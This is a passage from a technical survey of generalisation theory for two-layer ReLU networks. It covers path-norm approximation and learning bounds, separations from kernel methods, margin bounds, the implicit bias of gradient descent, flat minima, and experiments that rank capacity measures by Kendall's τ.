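Functions outside the Barron space can still be approximated, but the norm has to grow. Li and Yang (2026), in *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations*, studied functions with k bounded derivatives, where 2 ≤ k < (d + 3)/2. They required the network to match the function's first derivatives as well as its values. With width h and path norm at most K, the error is at most a constant times

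max( h^(−(k−1)/d) , K^(−(k−1)/((d+3)/2 − k)) )

With ten inputs and two derivatives, halving this bound takes about 1,000 times the width and 23 times the norm. With 100 inputs and two derivatives, halving it takes about 8 × 10^14 times the norm. The theorem gives an upper bound and involves no training data, but it suggests that two derivatives are far too few to keep the norm small when there are many inputs.

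### Learning with a path-norm penalty

The Rademacher bound uses the norm of the trained network, which one knows only after training. E and colleagues instead bounded the error using the norm of the target function, an "a priori" estimate. They minimise the average squared loss plus λ times the ℓ1-path norm, with λ at least 4√(2 ln(2d)/n). If the target has Barron norm M ≥ 1 and values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error of the minimiser is, up to constants and a factor logarithmic in n, at most

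M²/h + M √(ln d / n)

Noise with light tails adds only logarithmic factors. The argument compares the minimiser with the randomly drawn network above, which has a small error and a norm of at most 2M. The minimiser's penalised loss is no higher than that network's, which limits both its training loss and its norm. The Rademacher bound then limits the gap between training and population loss. The resulting estimate does not get worse as h increases.

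E and colleagues tested indirectly whether real targets have a small M. They trained networks of width 10,000 on 10,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes and on MNIST with its digits grouped into two classes. Their penalty was a tenth of the size the theorem requires.

| Data | Penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | ℓ1-path norm / √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | No | 100% | 84.5% | 58 |
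| CIFAR-10, two classes | Yes | 87.4% | 86.9% | 0.14 |
| MNIST, two groups | No | 100% | 98.8% | 58 |
| MNIST, two groups | Yes | 98.1% | 97.8% | 0.27 |

There are evidently low-norm networks that predict about as well as the others, though they make some training errors. This is encouraging, but the guarantee is still weak. If pixel values lie between −1 and 1, the constants in their theorem turn the 0.14 into a bound of about 2.5, while the loss itself cannot exceed ½.

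Later work improved the rate in n. Parhi and Nowak assumed Gaussian noise and a target in the variation space. For networks with an unpenalised linear term, they showed that the global minimiser with weight decay or a path-norm penalty has a mean squared error that falls as n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a faster rate over the whole space. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, obtained the same rate for the ℓ1-path norm without the linear term. They allow any noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and any width above a constant times n^(d/(2d+3)). Their estimator clips the minimiser's predictions at a fixed magnitude.

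They also proved that the penalised minimiser learns functions with k bounded derivatives at the rate n^(−2k/(2k+d)), up to a logarithmic factor, for whole numbers k below (d + 3)/2. This is again the best rate any method can achieve, but it is very slow when d is large (the curse of dimensionality). A path-norm penalty avoids the curse in the exponent only when the target has a small path norm.

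### The separation from kernel methods

A kernel method, with its hidden units fixed in advance, cannot penalise the same norm: Ongie and colleagues showed that no choice of kernel gives a norm equal to the least path norm. The difference affects how fast the error can fall:

| Target and method | Exponent of 1/n | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation space, penalised network | (d + 3)/(2d + 3) | 0.57 | 0.51 |
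| Variation space, best linear or kernel method | 3/(d + 3) | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Two bounded derivatives, best method of any kind | 4/(d + 4) | 0.29 | 0.04 |

With ten inputs, halving the squared error takes about 3.4 times as many examples for the network and 20 times as many for the best kernel method. With 100 inputs, it takes about 4 times as many for the network and 22 billion times as many for the kernel method. These rates describe the hardest functions in the space. E and colleagues ran an experiment with a single ReLU unit as the target. With ten inputs, they estimated exponents of 1.18 for the network and 0.50 for a kernel method. With 1,000 inputs, the estimates were 1.02 and 0.14.

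Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, approached the separation through covering numbers. The covering number of a class at scale ε is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that contain all its functions, with distance measured as the root mean square difference on a sample. Its logarithm plays the part that ln|F| played for a finite class. For networks with ℓ1-path norm at most 1, an argument from complexity bounds gives a logarithm of order (ln d)/ε². Liu and colleagues lowered this to

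C d ε^(−2d/(d+2)), for d ≥ 5

where C does not depend on d. By contrast, results they cite show that kernel methods need at least of the order of ε^(−d) examples to approximate even one ReLU unit to within ε. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ε^(−2d/(d+2)) is about 46 and ε^(−d) is 10 billion.

The separation is very large, but the improvement on 1/ε² is modest. Because the new bound has a factor of d in place of ln d, it is smaller only when ε is below about 0.01 for ten inputs and 10^(−34) for 100, ignoring constants. The error rate, n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)), is also slightly slower than Parhi and Nowak's, but its dependence on d is known and mild, whereas the constants in the faster rate might grow exponentially with d. The result assumes bounded inputs, a target in the Barron space and labels with light tails.

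### When counting weights gives the better bound

Wang and Lin (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, put both ways of measuring capacity into one bound. They penalise the path norm with the constant terms included, and assume Gaussian noise and inputs in the unit ball. Besides the approximation error, which falls as h grows, the minimiser's mean squared error contains a term proportional to

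min( hd ln n / n , √(d ln n / n) )

The left entry grows with the number of weights, as VC dimension does. It has no square root because squared loss allows a faster rate than the general VC bound. The right entry depends on the norm but not on width. The two are equal when h = √(n/(d ln n)). Ignoring constants, this is about 7 hidden units with 100 inputs and 50,000 examples, and about 57 with 5 million examples. The left entry gives the better bound only below that width.

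As the width h grows, the whole bound falls, rises until the norm starts to determine it, and then falls again towards a constant. For very large n, the bound is smallest at a narrow width, where it shrinks at the rate (d ln n/n)^((d+3)/(2d+3)), slightly faster than the square-root rate. For moderate n, wide networks can have the smaller bound if the target is large compared with the noise. The narrow network's faster rate may be due to the method of proof, since Li, Liu and Shi obtained the same exponent for arbitrarily wide networks.

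### Finding the minimiser

All these learning results concern a global minimiser of a loss with an explicit penalty. None covers the network that plain gradient descent finds without a penalty, and E and colleagues call this gap the most unsatisfactory aspect of their result.

Even with the penalty, reaching the minimum can be hard. Liu and colleagues describe an exact method for networks with more than n hidden units. It lists every activation pattern a single unit can have on the training data and solves a convex problem with separate weights for each pattern. A data matrix of rank r allows up to 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r patterns. For 1,000 examples and rank 10, this limit is about 4 × 10^25, so the method is practical only for data of very low rank. They also cite a result that standard gradient descent cannot avoid the curse of dimensionality over the whole Barron space. Targets that arise in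 practice may be easier, and training may favour low-norm functions without any penalty.

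## Margins, and whether training makes them large

A small path norm alone cannot limit classification error, because shrinking the output weights brings the norm arbitrarily close to 0 without changing any prediction. The norm is informative only relative to the margin, which shrinks by the same factor. The bound is therefore useful only if training produces networks with a low ratio of path norm to margin.

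### The ramp loss and the margin bound

The usual name for the margin-based loss introduced earlier, which falls in a straight line from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin γ, is the ramp loss. Its average over the training examples is the training margin loss L̂_γ(f). For networks with path norm at most B, the margin bound was

L(f) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + 4BR/(γ√n) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Halving the output weights halves both B and γ, so the right-hand side stays the same. Raising γ alone lowers the middle term but raises L̂_γ(f), because more examples have margins below γ.

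The bound requires B and γ to be fixed before training, but they can be chosen afterwards if δ is divided over a list of values, as before. Because only the ratio of B to γ matters, a single list for BR/γ is enough: 1, 1.01, 1.01² and so on, where the k-th value gets the share δ/(k(k + 1)). Rounding the observed ratio up to the next value on the list raises the middle term by at most 1%. If BR/γ is about 1,000, the rounded value is the 696th on the list. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term then rises from 0.022 to 0.041. This increase grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of BR/γ, so it is small for any ratio that arises in practice.

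### An effective number of parameters

The middle term equals 4√(N/n), where N = (BR/γ)². The VC bound contains √(dh/n), up to constants and logarithms, so N takes the place of the number of weights. In the toy case, network A has path norm 4√2, margin 2 and inputs of length √2, which gives N = 16. Splitting each of its units into copies changes the weight count but not N:

| Copies of each unit | Width h | dh | N |
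|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 40 | 80 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16 |

Network B has the same dh as the original A, but its N is about 47.

N is only loosely a number of parameters, since it depends on the data and on the choice of γ, and N numbers are generally not enough to describe the network. A sampling argument suggests that N is closer to a number of hidden units, each of which has a weight vector with d coordinates. Suppose we draw m units at random, with probabilities proportional to |v_j| ‖u_j‖, give each the same total weight B, and average them. At any input, the average has the same expected score as the original network and a variance of at most B²R²/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, it differs from the original score by γ or more with probability at most N/m. With m = 20N units, the sampled network therefore disagrees with the original on at most 5% of the examples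 with margin γ, on average.

The analogy also fails in low dimensions. For the narrow spike in one dimension, N is in the hundreds of thousands, although three hidden units compute the spike exactly.

### Bartlett's result

The idea that the size of the weights can matter more than their number predates the path norm. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, developed it using the fat-shattering dimension, a version of VC dimension that takes account of scale. A class of functions γ-shatters the points x_1, …, x_m if there are thresholds r_1, …, r_m such that, for every choice of signs b_i, some f in the class satisfies

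b_i (f(x_i) − r_i) ≥ γ for every i

The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters. It can be finite at every scale even when the VC dimension is infinite.

In the conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, Bartlett proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every f in the class is at most the share of training examples with margin below γ plus

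√( (2/n) (V ln(50en/V) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ)) )

where V is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16. The constants are large. With 50,000 examples, the bound is already vacuous when V = 100.

Bartlett then bounded V for two-layer networks with any number of sigmoid hidden units, whose outputs stay within a fixed range. If the absolute output weights add up to at most A, V is at most of order A²d/γ², up to logarithmic factors. If the absolute weights into each hidden unit also add up to at most A, and the input coordinates are at most R_∞ in absolute value, V is at most of order R_∞² A⁶ (ln d)/γ⁴. The proof uses the sampling idea above, in the form of Bernard Maurey's lemma that an average of a few hidden units can approximate any network with limited output weights.

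The first of these bounds has no counterpart for ReLU networks. A ReLU network's output weights can be made arbitrarily small by scaling up its hidden weights, without changing the function it computes, so a limit on the output weights alone excludes no functions. Under the second set of limits, a ReLU network has ℓ1-path norm at most A², and the later Rademacher bound gives a capacity of order R_∞² A⁴ (ln d)/γ², which depends less strongly on both A and γ than the second bound does.

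Bartlett offered the result as a plausible explanation of why networks with more weights than examples can generalise, and as support for weight decay and early stopping. The explanation applies only if trained networks have small weights and fit the training data with a good margin.

### Why cross-entropy training makes norms grow

Checking that condition requires comparing norms fairly. Most classifiers are trained with the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))). This loss is positive for every finite score. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its scores by a number above 1 lowers the loss further. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the norm of the weights goes to infinity as the loss approaches 0.

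Doubling the output weights of network A, for example, reduces its average loss from 0.127 to 0.018 and raises its path norm from 5.66 to 11.31 without changing any prediction. The final norm of a trained network therefore depends largely on when training stopped. If training stopped at margin 1 for network B and at margin 2 for A, B would have the smaller path norm (4.83 against 5.66) but the larger norm-to-margin ratio (4.83 against 2.83). Neyshabur and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that this makes it meaningless to compare the raw norms of networks from different training methods.

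They also allowed a small share of the training examples to fall below γ instead of using the smallest margin, because a single odd example can determine the minimum and adding examples can only lower it. Shares between 0.1% and 10% gave almost the same trends, and they used the 5th percentile to compare true and random labels.

The margin bound allows γ to be the 5th percentile of the training margins instead of the minimum. Suppose that one of 50,000 training images has margin 0.01 and the rest have margin at least 1. N is 10,000 times as large with γ = 0.01 as with γ = 1, but with γ = 1 that one image adds at most 0.00002 to the training margin loss. With γ at the 5th percentile, the images below it add at most 0.05 to the loss.

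### The largest margin under weak weight decay

When the objective includes an explicit penalty on the weights, minimising it leads to a low ratio. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2019) considered the network that minimises the logistic loss plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, s. They proved that its normalised margin approaches the largest value the architecture allows as λ goes to 0. For a two-layer network without constant terms, the normalised margin is the smallest training margin divided by s.

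The reason is a trade-off between the two parts of the objective. If the normalised margin is m, the smallest margin is sm and the loss is roughly e^(−sm), so the objective is about

e^(−sm) + λs

The objective is minimised at s = ln(m/λ)/m. For small λ, its value there is about λ ln(1/λ)/m, which is lowest when m is largest. Since s is twice the path norm once the units are balanced, the network with the largest normalised margin also has the lowest ratio of path norm to margin. Like the smallest path norm, the largest normalised margin cannot get worse as width increases.

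The theorem assumes that some network of the given architecture fits all the training labels. It also concerns the global minimum, although Wei and colleagues showed that an approximate minimum has an approximately maximal margin.

They showed that the penalty can matter by constructing a distribution on which a network with weight decay needs far fewer examples than a kernel method. The first two coordinates of an input are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when the label is +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) when it is −1. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs unrelated to the label. Four hidden units can compute |x_1| − |x_2|, which has margin 1 and path norm 4. Every input has length √(d − 1), so N is at most 16(d − 1) for the network with the largest normalised margin, and on the order of d examples are enough.

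The kernel method in the comparison uses the neural tangent kernel, which treats the network as a linear function of small changes to its random starting weights. This describes training when the weights barely move. Wei and colleagues proved that, with up to order d² examples, every predictor of this kind built from the training data has an error above some fixed constant. A heuristic explanation is that the kernel does not favor the first two coordinates and cannot change its features during training, so it has to distinguish the label, x_1² − x_2², from about d²/2 independent quadratic functions of the input.

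The ℓ1-path norm gives an even better bound on this distribution. Each of the four units uses a single coordinate, so the ℓ1-path norm is also 4, and no coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value. A network with the largest margin relative to its ℓ1-path norm therefore needs only on the order of ln d examples.

Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent comes close to the global minimum in a polynomial number of steps if the network is infinitely wide and its activation is differentiable, which the ReLU is not. The noise amounts to reinitializing a fraction of the units at every step, and this fraction shrinks exponentially with d. A finite network would presumably need exponentially many units to approximate this process, so the result does not conflict with the hardness of learning intersections of halfspaces.

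### Gradient descent without a penalty

Most of the experiments on width used no weight decay, so any preference for large margins had to come from training itself. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a linear rule separates the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss for a linear predictor converges in direction to the predictor with the largest margin for its length. Convergence is very slow, because the distance from the limiting direction after T steps is generally of order 1/ln T. Ignoring constants, a distance of 0.1 takes about 22,000 steps and a distance of 0.05 takes about 485 million. However, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) cites a result by Ohad Shamir that long before convergence, the predictor has a large enough margin on enough of the examples to generalise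 well.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the scores by a fixed power of c. For two-layer ReLU networks without an output bias, the power is 2. Their results for ReLU networks apply to gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to 0, and require that at some time the loss is low enough to guarantee zero training error.

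The main step is to show that a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases from that time on. For the exponential loss, let q_i = y_i f(x_i), let Q = Σ_i e^(−q_i) be the total training loss, and let ρ be the length of the vector θ of all the weights.

1. Since the scores scale as the square of the weights, θ·∇q_i = 2q_i. Under gradient flow, ρ²/2 therefore grows at the rate 2 Σ_i e^(−q_i) q_i. Each q_i is at least ln(1/Q), so this rate is at least 2Q ln(1/Q).
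2. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. That speed is at least the speed of movement directly away from the origin, which is the growth rate of ρ²/2 divided by ρ.
3. Combining these inequalities shows that ln(1/Q) grows by at least as large a percentage as ρ² in any short period.

The ratio ln(1/Q)/ρ² therefore never falls. It differs from the normalised margin by at most (ln n)/ρ², which goes to 0 because the weights grow without limit.

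The result carries over to the path norm. Under gradient flow, ‖u_j‖² and v_j² grow at the same rate for each unit, so their difference stays at its starting value. Half the sum of squares therefore exceeds the path norm by at most a constant, while both go to infinity. Late in training, the ratio of path norm to margin therefore falls as the normalised margin rises.

Training does not necessarily make the ratio as small as possible. Lyu and Li proved that every limiting direction of the weights satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimising ρ² with every margin at least 1. These conditions are the constrained version of a zero gradient, and Vardi notes that a point satisfying them need not even be a local optimum.

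Even a local optimum can have a much larger path norm than its margins require. Suppose there are n inputs of length 1, all with label +1, and each pair has the same tiny negative inner product. Suppose also that the network has one hidden unit per example, with a weight vector pointing towards that example and a positive output weight. Each unit is off for all the other examples, so training only makes its weight vector longer. This network satisfies the KKT conditions, and its path norm is n when every margin is 1. A single unit pointing towards the sum of the inputs achieves the same margins with a path norm of about √n. With 10,000 examples, the first path norm is about 100 times the second. Random starting weights do not look like this, but the theorem of Lyu and Li applies equally to both networks.

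They also proved a version for gradient descent with finite steps, but it requires a smooth network and so excludes the ReLU. In their experiments, convolutional networks trained on MNIST with a constant step size had a normalised margin of only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Increasing the step size as the loss fell raised the margin to about 0.0012. The margin was still growing long after training error had reached zero, so a network trained for the usual time may be far from the limit.

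### Very wide networks

In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) studied infinitely wide networks trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss without a penalty, with initial units pointing in every direction. They proved that if training converges in direction, the limit has the largest margin among all functions with the same variation norm, and hence the lowest ratio of norm to margin that any network can achieve.

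The starting directions matter partly because of how individual units grow. A balanced unit's share of the path norm grows at a rate proportional to its size and to how well its output agrees with the labels, weighted mostly towards examples with small margins. If some units start near the best directions, they therefore outgrow the others exponentially. In the example with one unit per training input, no unit points towards the sum of the inputs.

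The theorem has three main gaps:

- It assumes that training converges in direction, which Chizat and Bach leave as an open question.
- It gives no rate, either in training time or in the number of units needed to approximate infinite width.
- It requires differentiable units, so it covers the squared ReLU but not the ReLU. A separate theorem for the ReLU replaces the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs and needs an assumption that Chizat and Bach call "arguably too strong".

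They also showed when the largest margin is big enough to be useful. Suppose that inputs with different labels are still at least Δ apart after projection onto some r-dimensional subspace. The error of the largest-margin network is then at most of order (R/Δ)^((r+3)/2)/√n, up to a constant that depends on r and a very slightly larger exponent. For the corresponding kernel method, which trains only the output weights, they proved the bound only with r = d. If R/Δ = 10 and two of 15 input dimensions determine the label, the factor (R/Δ)^((r+3)/2) is about 316 for the network and a billion for the kernel method. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the kernel method is that much worse.

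Chizat and Bach trained networks with 1,000 ReLU units on data where the label depended on two coordinates and the rest were noise. Training both layers gave lower test error than training the output layer alone. They also trained a network from very large starting weights, with a standard deviation of 40. The classifier first approached the largest-margin solution for the tangent kernel and only much later the one for the variation norm. The starting scale and the stopping time can therefore determine which kind of norm training keeps small.

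### Path-SGD

Path-SGD, from 2015, was an earlier attempt to change the bias of training directly. It divides the gradient for each weight by the sum, over all paths through that weight, of the squared product of the other weights on the path. In a two-layer network with one output, it divides the gradient for u_j by v_j² and the gradient for v_j by ‖u_j‖².

These divisions cancel the effect of rescaling. In the earlier single-unit example, Path-SGD moves the rescaled network from u = 10 and v = 0.1 to u = 11 and v = 0.11. Its output is then 1.21, the same as for the network that starts from u = v = 1.

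Neyshabur and colleagues reported that Path-SGD generalised better than stochastic gradient descent in both feedforward and recurrent networks. They used this as evidence that the training method affects which zero-error solution one gets. However, lower test error does not by itself show that the norm-to-margin ratio was lower, and rescaling-invariant updates do not guarantee a low ratio.

### Minima that are stable under large steps

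Recent work has examined whether the step size biases training toward particular solutions. Near a minimum in one dimension, the loss is about ½aθ², where θ is the displacement from the minimum and a is the curvature. A gradient step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηa, so θ grows in magnitude if a is above 2/η. With many weights, the same limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Gradient descent with large steps can therefore settle only at flat minima. In practice, this eigenvalue often hovers around 2/η during training, a regime known as the edge of stability.

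For networks with one input and squared loss, flatness is enough to prevent overfitting. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) proves that the generalisation gap vanishes as the sample size n grows and that, strictly inside the range of the data, the error shrinks at the nearly optimal rate of n^(−4/5).

The result becomes much weaker with many inputs. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, proved that a flat solution satisfies

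Σ_j g_j |v_j| ‖u_j‖ ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2 × training loss)

where the training loss is half the mean squared error. The left-hand side is a path norm in which each unit has a weight g_j that depends on the data. This weight contains the square of the share of examples for which the unit is on. A unit that is on for 1% of the examples therefore has a weight of order 1/10,000, and its contribution to the ordinary path norm can be very large without making the minimum unstable. The reason is that changing the weights of such a unit affects few predictions, so it adds little to the curvature of the loss.

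If the inputs are uniform on a ball of radius 1, the weight of a unit whose boundary lies at distance t from the centre behaves like (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = ½, this is 1/8 for d = 1 and 1/4,096 for d = 10. High-dimensional balls also have room for many units that are each active in a different small cap near the surface. Liang and colleagues used such units to construct functions that are hard to learn even though they satisfy the flatness condition.

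They showed that the worst generalisation gap among flat solutions falls at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)) and no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), up to logarithmic factors. For solutions with a small path norm, they give a rate of about n^(−1/4) in any dimension. The lower bound for flat solutions falls more slowly than this only when d is above 7. With ten inputs, halving the gap takes 16 times as many examples at the low-norm rate and at least about 45 times as many for flat solutions. With 100 inputs, flat solutions need at least 10^15 times as many.

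They found the same pattern in experiments. They trained networks of width 2,048 on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each hidden unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples but kept large weights, an effect they call "neural shattering". With a small step size and weight decay, all units stayed active and the weights stayed small. The mean squared error was about 1.1 for the first network and 0.055 for the second. They call these training errors in one passage, but the values make sense only as errors relative to the true function, since the noise had variance 1 and the first network overfitted.

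For classification, flatness fails even with one input. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, considered n equally spaced points between −1 and 1 with arbitrary labels. They constructed a network that fits every label with margin γ and whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most of order

(n²γ + 1) e^(−γ)

This goes to 0 as γ grows, because the logistic loss is almost flat where the scores are large. With noisy labels, the network can therefore overfit badly even where its loss is arbitrarily flat.

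The norm-to-margin ratio does reveal this failure. If the labels alternate, the slope of the function must switch between γ(n − 1) and −γ(n − 1) at each of the n − 2 inner points. The formula for functions on a line then gives a path norm of at least 2γ(n − 1)(n − 2). With 100 points, the ratio is at least 19,404 for any γ, so the margin bound is vacuous, as it should be for arbitrary labels.

Qiao and Wang also proved that limiting the size of the weights restores a bound on the generalisation gap. If the learned function also has a small enough excess loss to begin with, flatness gives a nearly optimal rate in the region between the outermost inputs at which the true label is uncertain.

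### Estimating the bias from gradients

One can also try to estimate the bias of a training method from a trained network instead of deriving it. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, assume that the final weights minimise the training loss plus some unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the gradient of the penalty must cancel the gradient of the loss, so they fit the coefficients of a chosen family of penalties to make the two gradients cancel as closely as possible. The method recovered known ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties and the squared penalty that theory predicts for early stopping. They also used it to estimate the effect of dropout in deep networks.

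Applying this method to the path norm would raise two problems. First, when every hidden unit is balanced, the path norm and half the sum of squares have the same gradient, u_j for the hidden weights and v_j for the output weight, and the method cannot separate penalties with parallel gradients, a limitation Rudoler and colleagues discuss in general terms. Second, the KKT conditions for the largest margin make the weights a weighted sum of the margins' gradients, as a squared penalty also does. The network with one unit per example would therefore fit a squared penalty perfectly, although its ratio of path norm to margin is about √n times the lowest possible. A good fit indicates which penalty the final weights are consistent with, but one still has to measure the ratio.

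## How the measures did in experiments

A capacity measure can succeed in three separate ways. Lower values can go with smaller generalisation gaps, so that it ranks networks correctly. Lowering the measure can cause the gap to narrow. Its bound can also be numerically useful, which for an error rate means well below 1. Multiplying a bound by a million makes it vacuous but doesn't change how it ranks networks. A measure can also rank networks well only because a third factor, such as depth, affects both it and the gap.

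In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues tested how four measures rank networks, using the three observations that they wanted a good measure to account for. The measures were the ℓ2 norm (here the product of the layers' Frobenius norms), the ℓ1-path norm, the ℓ2-path norm and the product of the layers' spectral norms, each divided by the 5th-percentile margin on the training examples. Their plots leave out factors that depend only on depth or width.

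### True and random labels

One experiment compared true and random labels using a version of VGG, a deep convolutional network for images, with eight convolutional and two fully connected layers. Each network was trained on a CIFAR-10 subset, with either true or random labels and no weight decay, until the cross-entropy loss fell below 0.0001. The subsets varied in size, and every network reached zero training error.

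All four measures were higher for random labels than for true labels, and the gap widened as the subsets grew, most clearly for the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ2-path norm. Neyshabur and colleagues had expected the gap to widen because each extra random label requires new capacity, whereas a network that has learned the true pattern needs little more to fit another image that follows it. All the networks had the same architecture, so leaving out the depth and width factors does not affect the comparison.

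The theory already implies part of this result. For two-layer networks with two classes, the upper bound on Rademacher complexity implies that F_B can fit almost every random labelling of n inputs with margin γ only if, approximately,

N = (BR/γ)² ≥ n/4

On random labels, N must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of examples, whatever the training method. In the experiment, the measures stayed lower on true labels, which no theorem guarantees.

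### Different solutions with zero training error

Neyshabur and colleagues used the same deep network to compare solutions that fit the same data but perform differently on new data. They trained it on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a "confusion set" of randomly labelled images, whose size they varied. The network could fit both sets, so its error on the correctly labelled images was always zero. Test error rose with the size of the confusion set, and so did the norm-based measures.

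This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ratio has to rise eventually. By the same argument as before, fitting m random labels with a comparable margin requires N to be at least about m/4 in a two-layer network. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) later pointed out in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that random labels change the dataset artificially, so conclusions from such tests may not carry over to networks trained in the usual way.

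### Wider networks

Only the width experiment used two-layer ReLU networks. Neyshabur and colleagues repeated their 2014 experiment on MNIST, and test error again kept falling as width increased beyond the 32 hidden units needed to fit the training data.

All four measures fell as width increased up to 128 units. Above that width, the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ1-path norm rose while test error was still falling. The spectral norm also rose somewhat beyond 512 units. Only the ℓ2-path norm seemed to follow the test error.

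However, the capacity that the ℓ2-path norm guarantees is proportional to

h × (ℓ2-path norm / γ)²

and the plot leaves out the factor h. The factor is necessary because splitting the hidden units lowers the ℓ2-path norm without changing the function. From 128 to 1,280 units, for example, the square of the plotted ratio would have to fall by more than a factor of ten before the capacity fell at all. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that, with the factor restored, the ℓ2-path norm does not explain why test error falls.

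The plots do not include the path norm Σ_j ‖u_j‖ ‖v_j‖ itself, and the measures they do include don't determine whether it rose or fell. The path norm is at least the ℓ2-path norm, which fell. It is at most the ℓ1-path norm and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at most the product of the two layers' Frobenius norms, both of which rose. If ‖u_j‖ and ‖v_j‖ were nearly equal for every unit, which long training tends to produce, the path norm was close to the product of the Frobenius norms and probably rose.

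Neyshabur and colleagues also tried combining the norm of the weights with sharpness, which measures how much perturbing the weights increases the training loss. Sharpness alone did badly, since rescaling the weights can change it arbitrarily. The combination separated true from random labels and ranked the solutions from the confusion-set test correctly, but on the MNIST networks it too stopped improving at about 128 units. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that none of the measures they examined could explain everything they observed.

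### Ranking thousands of networks

The results of three experiments with a few networks each could easily be coincidence. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and computed over 40 measures for them. Their main set, trained on CIFAR-10, covers all 3^7 = 2,187 combinations of three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, because after a fixed number of steps some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

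They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. For each pair of networks with measures μ_1 and μ_2 and gaps g_1 and g_2, one computes

sign(μ_1 − μ_2) × sign(g_1 − g_2)

Each pair scores 1 if the measure orders it correctly and −1 if it orders it wrongly, and τ is the average score over all pairs. A perfect ranking has τ = 1, and guessing gives about 0. If there are no ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is (1 + τ)/2.

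A measure can reach a fairly high τ by tracking a single hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that captured the effect of depth perfectly but was otherwise random would have τ = 0.362. They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter. They averaged these values for each of the seven hyperparameters, then averaged the seven results to get a score they called Ψ. The depth-only measure has Ψ = 0.11.

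| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| VC-dimension bound | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| ℓ2-path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.438 | 0.256 |
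| True gap plus noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Jiang and colleagues call the ℓ2-path norm the "path norm" and use its square, which gives the same ranking. It was by far the best of the norms in the table, and its Ψ was higher than that of an estimate of the true gap with an error of about five percentage points. The VC-dimension bound and the number of weights ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly, because deeper and wider networks tended to have smaller gaps.

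The success of the ℓ2-path norm was uneven:

| Hyperparameter that varies | τ for the ℓ2-path norm | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.934 | 97% |
| Weight decay | 0.338 | 67% |
| Dropout | 0.270 | 64% |
| Batch size | 0.252 | 63% |
| Width | 0.178 | 59% |
| Optimiser | 0.153 | 58% |
| Learning rate | 0.049 | 52% |

If depth is excluded, the average falls from 0.311 to 0.207. For width, the rule that the wider network always has the smaller gap scored 0.171, and the ℓ2-path norm did only slightly better.

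The scores for depth and width are also for a quantity that gives no guarantee by itself, because Jiang and colleagues left out the width factor, as Neyshabur and colleagues had done in their plots. For fully connected networks, the guarantee multiplies the squared norm by about 4h for every layer. Restoring this factor would therefore raise the measure most for deeper and wider networks, which tend to do better. The scores for the other five hyperparameters would stay the same, because those hyperparameters don't affect the architecture.

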